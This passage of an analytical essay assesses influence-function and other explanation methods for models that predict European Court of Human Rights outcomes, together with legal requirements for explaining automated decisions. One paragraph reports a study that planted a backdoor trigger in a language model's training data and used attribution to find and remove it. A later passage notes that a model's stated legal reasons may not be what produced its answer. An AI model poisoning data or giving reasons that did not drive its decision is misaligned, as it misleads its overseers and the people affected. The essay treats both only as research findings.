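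Cotterell and Valvoda's finding that negative precedents matter less than positive ones is also weaker than it looks. In the simple model, the correlation for claimed applied precedents is more than six times as high for positive as for negative ones, but the percentiles are closer, at 67 and 56. In the joint model, both percentiles are 57.

They also find much larger correlations for claimed than for cited precedents, seemingly only because cited precedents are rarer. In the simple model, cited precedents of every type are further from the 50th percentile than claimed ones, though the difference is small for applied-positive precedents, at 73 for cited and 67 for claimed. So the model's scores mostly pick out cases with the same Articles and the same result, and only slightly distinguish the ones the judge cited.

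Rarity could also explain why, in the simple model, the correlation with distinguished-negative precedents is more strongly negative for Articles with many training cases, such as Article 6 with 4,434, than for rarer ones. An Article such as Article 7, with 24 training cases and three test cases, has so few precedents that its correlation must be close to zero. Cotterell and Valvoda instead infer from the result that more data would probably not help and might make the models less human-like.

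The comparisons between models are safe from this problem, since all four models have the same labels and therefore the same ceilings.

### Why opposite outcomes get low scores

Under the formula, a negative score means that a past case is helpful. But Cotterell and Valvoda treat a positive correlation as agreement with judges, which makes sense only if they first reversed the sign. They don't mention doing so, and the documentation of PyPI's *Influence Functions for PyTorch*, one reimplementation of Koh and Liang's program, doesn't define the sign either. They probably did reverse it, because past cases with the same outcome should normally help, and these have the positive correlations. If they didn't, their main result would mean that applied precedents make the predictions worse. It would be worth checking the sign in their code before relying on the results.

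Even with the sign reversed, a negative correlation for distinguished precedents is hard to interpret. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) break a score of this kind into three factors: the direction in which the training case moves the model's output, the direction that would improve the prediction for the test case, and how similarly the model treats the two texts. In the simple model, a breach raises the probability and a rejection lowers it. Suppose Ben loses because of the drugs in the envelope. If the model treats his case as very similar to Anna's, her victory raises his probability when it should be lower, so her case counts as harmful.

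The negative correlations therefore suggest that the simple model treats distinguished precedents as similar to the new case and is misled by them, not that it overlooks them. This supports the authors' view that the model cannot distinguish. But a better model would not produce the positive correlation that the authors seem to be looking for. Once it had learned why the drugs matter, Anna's case would mislead it less, and the score would move towards zero.

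The joint model's small positive correlations may come from its three-way choice. When the model gives most of the probability to the null outcome, it learns from both past breaches and past rejections that somebody is likely to claim the Article, so a rejection can improve the prediction of a breach. This effect would appear even if the model had learned nothing about distinguishing, although the authors see the joint model as a step towards using distinguished precedent.

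### Whether the scores match retraining

All of these results assume that the scores approximate the effect of deleting a case. Koh and Liang tested this assumption with logistic regression, a simple model without hidden layers, on images of handwritten digits. Their estimates closely matched the actual changes after retraining.

For neural networks, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that influence scores often poorly match the effect of removing an example and retraining. They are much closer to a different quantity, which is roughly the effect of removing the example while keeping the model close to its current weights and predictions. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, add that an example's influence fades as training continues, even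 when training involves no randomness.

The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss. Valvoda and Cotterell trained for at most ten epochs (passes through the data) and stopped when the loss on separate validation cases no longer improved, so their models may not meet this condition.

The results also depend on what is measured. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a language model, on data that included planted wrong answers, and then tried to find the planted examples. One gradient-based method scored 0.87 out of 1 when it measured influence on the answer, but 0.48 when it used the loss on the whole response. Removing the top tenth of the examples found by the answer-based version cut the success rate of the planted trigger from 81 to about 5 per cent, so attribution can find examples that cause a behaviour. Valvoda and Cotterell's loss covers all 14 Articles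 at once, so a score for only the Article in dispute might give clearer results.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues published a more direct test in *Under the Influence* (November 2026). They trained small language models with and without the sentences containing a particular fact or grammatical construction, then checked whether influence scores picked out those sentences. On average they did, but the results for facts were weak. With models trained on Wikipedia, only 19 per cent of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, while 66 per cent mentioned only one. A similar weakness in law would produce past cases that are on the right subject but do not settle the disputed point.

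Newer methods track influence through the whole training run. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) tests the resulting influence scores by retraining from a saved state with the data in the same order, and finds that their validity depends on how the model was trained. Direct checks take a lot of computation because random variation between runs can hide the effect of one example. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test that needed 2,550 training runs to measure the effect of removing 50 examples from the training data of a small GPT-2 model.

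Valvoda and Cotterell report no check of this kind, but one is feasible. Removing 50 cases one at a time and retraining the model from ten different random starts would take 510 runs, or at most 1,020 hours on one graphics card. Half of the 50 could be precedents that judges cited, and half uncited cases with the same Articles and outcomes. The results would show whether the cited cases affect the model more than the uncited ones.

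## What an explanation must do for a legal decision

Even if retraining showed that influence scores accurately identify the past cases behind a prediction, a lawyer would still need to know whether a list of those cases is the kind of explanation the law requires. Cotterell and Valvoda discuss these requirements in their 2024 paper on ethics, written with Alec Thompson and Simone Teufel.

Valvoda and colleagues start from the principle that people must be able to understand the law that governs them. When a court gives reasons, people can follow the law and challenge decisions they think are wrong. An identifiable person must also answer for the decision. At present, judges answer to the public and lawyers answer to their clients.

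Software makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a decision, a problem the paper compares to that of self-driving cars. Manufacturers usually deny responsibility for a crash if the car was only assisting the driver, and accept it if the car was driving itself. Responsibility is harder to assign when the car drives but a human must be ready to take over. A judge who supervises a model that does part of the legal reasoning would be in a similar position.

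*State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case, concerned a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Loomis objected to its use in his sentencing because the method was secret and he could not challenge its scientific validity. According to Valvoda and colleagues, the court rejected this argument because the data the program used were public, even though the algorithm was not. They add that courts in such cases rely on a human judge remaining responsible for the decision.

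Cotterell and Valvoda are right to find this worrying, because knowing the inputs does not tell a defendant how the program weighed them. It is as if a court told Ben, the prisoner in the earlier example, that it had read about the drugs in his envelope, but did not say whether they decided his case. A judge who cannot inspect the program can take formal responsibility for the sentence but cannot defend the part of it that rests on the score.

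### Lawyers before judges

Cotterell and Valvoda recommend that researchers concentrate on lawyers' work, which they consider safer to automate than judges' work. Judges in common law countries make law, and people disagree about what makes a judgment morally right, so the quality of a machine judge is hard to measure. A lawyer only has to persuade, and it is easy to see whether an argument succeeded. Law firms are also liable for malpractice, and clients can leave a firm that uses bad tools. Because firms choose their own software, a fault in one program should do less damage than a fault in a program every court uses. Cotterell and Valvoda concede that one or two suppliers could still come to dominate the market.

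This argument works best for disputes that reach a court. If a model wrongly predicts that a certain kind of claim will fail, lawyers may advise clients not to bring it. Courts then never issue the judgments that would have exposed the error, and the clients have no decision to appeal.

Valvoda and colleagues also set out the case for automation. Legal advice is expensive, its final cost is hard to predict, and its quality varies, so similar cases can end differently. They write that refusing to use the technology could be a moral failure comparable to withholding a new medical treatment. Some writers they discuss, such as Benjamin Alarie, go much further and expect that models with enough data and computing power will eventually answer any legal question correctly, and that litigants will have no direct way to contest the answers. In a milder version, human policymakers set goals, such as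 40 per cent fewer traffic accidents, and models write the rules to achieve them.

Another proposal is to let software decide cases in the lowest courts and keep human judges for appeals. This looks more practical, but it depends heavily on the software explaining its decisions, because an appellant has to show what was wrong with the first decision. If the software gives only a result, the appeal judge must decide the case from the beginning, and much of the saving is lost.

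### What European law requires

Staliūnaitė and colleagues, including Valvoda, overstate the reach of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, when they write that it "mandates that legal decisions must be explainable". Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's consent. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A judge who reads a model's prediction and then makes up her own mind is probably outside these rules. Her duty to give reasons comes from other law, including the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the Convention.

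Where the GDPR does apply, it requires a lot. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman who could not get a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated her a bad credit risk. The company behind the assessment told her only that it had given certain data about her equal weight. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that the company's information was false, because that information showed her to have very good credit.

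The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that she could contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), telling people how far different data about them would have changed the result may help. A company that claims trade secrets must show the material to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see, whereas in *Loomis* the algorithm stayed hidden.

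Influence scores would meet this standard only in part. They concern what the model actually did, and a short list of cases is easier to read than a formula. But they estimate how the prediction would change if the model had been trained on different past cases, whereas the Court of Justice suggests varying the person's own data. Ben would want to know whether he would have won if the guards had found no drugs. To answer that, someone would have to remove the drugs from his file and run the model again.

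The EU's AI Act comes closer to what Staliūnaitė and colleagues describe, because it also covers decisions that humans make with the help of AI. Under its *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects and involve a use the Act lists as high-risk, such as the administration of justice.

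It is less clear when this right takes effect. The EU AI Act's *Article 86* was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, then postponed the rules for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Provisions the amendment did not postpone kept the August 2026 date, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 86 is separate from the main rules for high-risk systems but depends on their definition of high risk, so lawyers could argue for either date.

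### Cause and justification

The Court of Justice wants an explanation to be true and also useful to someone who contests the decision, which are different requirements. An influence score is meant to measure what caused a prediction, while a judge's citation is part of a justification that other people can test regardless of what the judge was thinking.

Suppose a model predicts that Ben will lose, mainly because his file is worded like an old complaint about prison food. An accurate influence score would identify the food case, but no court would accept the similar wording as a reason. Suppose instead that a judge rejects Ben's claim because she dislikes him, but writes that the drugs justified the search. Although her stated reason is not the real cause of her decision, Ben's lawyer can test it on appeal by asking whether the guards found drugs and whether that allowed them to read the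 letter.

Comparing the causes of a model's predictions with a judge's justifications, as Valvoda and Cotterell do, may therefore seem unfair. Nobody knows which past cases influenced the judges. The ethics paper also points out that judges cite cases that support their conclusion, so their citations probably omit some of the precedents the losing side relied on. A model could respond to a relevant precedent and get no credit because the judge left it out.

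Cotterell and Valvoda want lawyers to use past cases as explanations of predictions. For this to work, the cases that influenced the model must also be cases that a lawyer could defend in court. Otherwise, the system can show either the real causes of the prediction, which no court would accept, or precedents that a court would accept but that had little to do with the prediction. Comparing the model with judges is a fair test of this proposal, but not of whether models reason worse than judges, because the comparison does not examine what influenced the judges.

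Even a perfect match would leave out the argument. Ben cannot learn from a list with Anna's case at the top whether the court will apply or distinguish that case, or that the answer depends on the drugs.

### Highlighted facts

Other methods are meant to identify the facts that mattered. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested two of them on their three-way LEGAL-BERT model. Integrated gradients starts from a blank text, moves gradually to the real one and adds up how strongly each word affects the prediction along the way. Contrastive explanations hide one paragraph at a time and measure how this affects the choice between two outcomes, such as a breach and a rejection. The researchers compared the results with the fact paragraphs that the judges mentioned in their reasoning.

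The correlations were between 0.003 and 0.094 in absolute value, while random scores reached 0.045. Yes-or-no labels limit how high these correlations can be, as they do for influence scores, but that limit can hardly explain such low values. Even the highest, 0.094, would be half the maximum possible correlation only if the judges had mentioned just 1 per cent or so of the paragraphs.

A different problem is that an explanation may rely on text the model never received. In one of the paper's examples, a Slovenian father complained about his lack of contact with his daughter, and the model correctly predicted that his claim under Article 6 would fail. The contrastive method ranked as most important a paragraph saying that a court had dismissed one of his requests because he had not submitted the required documents. This is a plausible reason, but it appears in paragraph 62 of the judgment,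 far beyond LEGAL-BERT's usual limit of 512 tokens. Unless the researchers fed in the text in some other way, the model never received that paragraph. They repeated the tests with Longformer, which accepts longer texts, and the correlations were still no higher than 0.06, so the cut-off does not fully explain the weak results.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues also looked for legal concepts inside the model. They trained a simple classifier to detect a concept, such as equality between the parties, in the numbers that LEGAL-BERT produces for a case. They then altered those numbers so that such a classifier could no longer find the concept, and checked whether the model's predictions got worse. They did this for 20 concepts related to fair trials and for seven kinds of legal argument, including distinguishing. None of the changes had a significant effect on the predictions.

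The paper reports that the largest fall in F1, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.26, from 0.39 to 0.13 for rejections. This comparison is probably mistaken, because the two scores seem to come from different sets of test cases. Among the fair-trial cases, the score stayed between 0.37 and 0.43 whichever concept the researchers erased.

This fits the paper's conclusion that the model does not rely on legal concepts, but the test is weak. For 11 of the 20 fair-trial concepts, the classifier had an F1 of zero on the test cases before anything was erased. Removing a concept that the classifier could not detect provides little evidence about whether the model uses it.

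Namazov and colleagues used two methods to extract passages from ten cases in which the court had found a breach of Article 6 or Article 8. One method, MaRC, searches for a small part of the text that is enough to preserve the model's prediction. The other, ISR, tries several ways of scoring words and picks the best one for each case. A legal expert also chose passages by hand. A second legal expert, who saw only the passages, then judged whether they supported a finding of a breach and whether they were enough to reach that finding.

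ISR's passages failed on both counts in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's failed in seven. Many were fragments such as "agreement . 7 . on". The expert's selections were shorter in total than MaRC's but far more often sufficient, because they were whole paragraphs or long unbroken passages. One expert's view of ten cases is limited evidence, but no lawyer could use fragments like these.

MaRC had nevertheless done well on the usual measures of whether an extract reflects the model's behaviour. On a scale where 1 is best, it scored 0.61 for how well its extracts preserved the model's confidence, compared with 0.25 for random extracts. So an extract can be fairly good evidence of what influenced the model's prediction and still be a poor justification. Even as evidence of what influenced the prediction, MaRC's extracts were incomplete, since the model's F1 was 0.58 with the extracts alone,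 compared with 0.77 with the full text and 0.51 with random extracts.

### Models that write reasons

Unlike these methods, large language models can write out an argument. Raina and colleagues also had three law students compare GPT-5.4's analyses with the court's in the 22 cases on freedom of expression. The court's test has four steps: whether the state interfered with the right, whether the law allowed it, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. GPT-5.4 included nearly all the steps even without being told what they were. The students rated how thoroughly it dealt with each step, and the averages ranged from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5, depending on the instructions.

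These ratings had almost no relation to whether the prediction was right. Analyses that ended in a correct prediction averaged 4.27, and those that ended in a wrong one averaged 4.20. An analysis that ends in a wrong prediction can still have value, since a dissenting judge can also write a good opinion. But a client could not tell from the quality of the writing whether the prediction was likely to be right.

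A written argument lets readers look for mistakes. In *Tergek*, the case about photocopies sent to a prisoner, GPT-5.4 wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" a finding that the restriction was unlawful. Under the court's test, that finding would have meant a violation, but GPT-5.4 went on to the next steps and did not base its prediction on the finding. It also gave weight to a Turkish ruling that a higher court had overturned. A lawyer can find both errors without knowing how the model works.

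Machine checking is less reliable so far. Raina and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro rate the same analyses. The models' ratings agreed with each other more than the students' ratings did, but correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33).

Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026) tested distinguishing directly in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*. They described cases from US trade secret law as short lists of facts, each favouring one side, and gave the models a chart of the legal issues the facts relate to. The hardest task was to find every difference that could justify another result. Ben's drugs would normally be such a difference. But if guards had found a blade in one of Anna's earlier letters and she had still won, Ben's lawyer could reply that her case raised the same security concern.

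| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| List the differences between two cases | 100% |
| Decide whether one difference can be emphasized or played down | 65–92% |
| List all the differences that matter | 11–34% |

The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b. The last score is low partly because one mistake made the whole list wrong. GPT-5 judged single differences correctly 92 per cent of the time, so it should get four in a row right about 72 per cent of the time. Yet no model scored above 34 per cent, so combining the steps seems to have been difficult in itself. The tests used puzzles with formal rules, not real judgments. Stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, have since come out, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

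A lawyer must also know whether a cited case is still good law. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave models the full text of 236 US Supreme Court decisions and asked which earlier cases each had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73 per cent of the time and GPT-5 71 per cent. An answer from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, listed a 1914 decision as overruling a case from 1925, which the dates show is impossible.

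### Whether a citation shows the cause

A citation that passes such checks may still have had no effect on the answer. Before writing its analysis, GPT-5.4 generated an average of 1,700 to 3,550 tokens of hidden reasoning, depending on the instructions, while the visible analysis averaged 960 to 1,340. OpenAI does not release the hidden reasoning, and the short summary it sometimes supplies was empty in up to half the cases. Raina and colleagues conclude that a fluent analysis does not guarantee that the stated reasons produced the decision.

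Their citations to precedent are especially weak evidence. To avoid errors in searching for cases, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the list of precedents the court had cited and asked it to insert them where they fit. A precedent may therefore appear in the finished analysis only because it was on the list.

Researchers could test whether a citation affects a model's prediction by changing the precedent. They could give the model Ben's file with Anna's case, then the same file with a version of her case in which she lost. If the model cites her case both times but makes the same prediction, the citation probably had little effect. Invented cases would suit this test better than famous ones, because the model may have learned the real results in training.

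How much it matters that an explanation describes how the model reached its output depends on who uses the model. A lawyer can check a written argument, adopt it as her own and answer for it, as she would with a junior colleague's draft, so how the model arrived at it matters little. If software alone makes the decision, the GDPR entitles the person affected to know the procedure it actually applied, and a good argument that had no part in the decision would not be enough.
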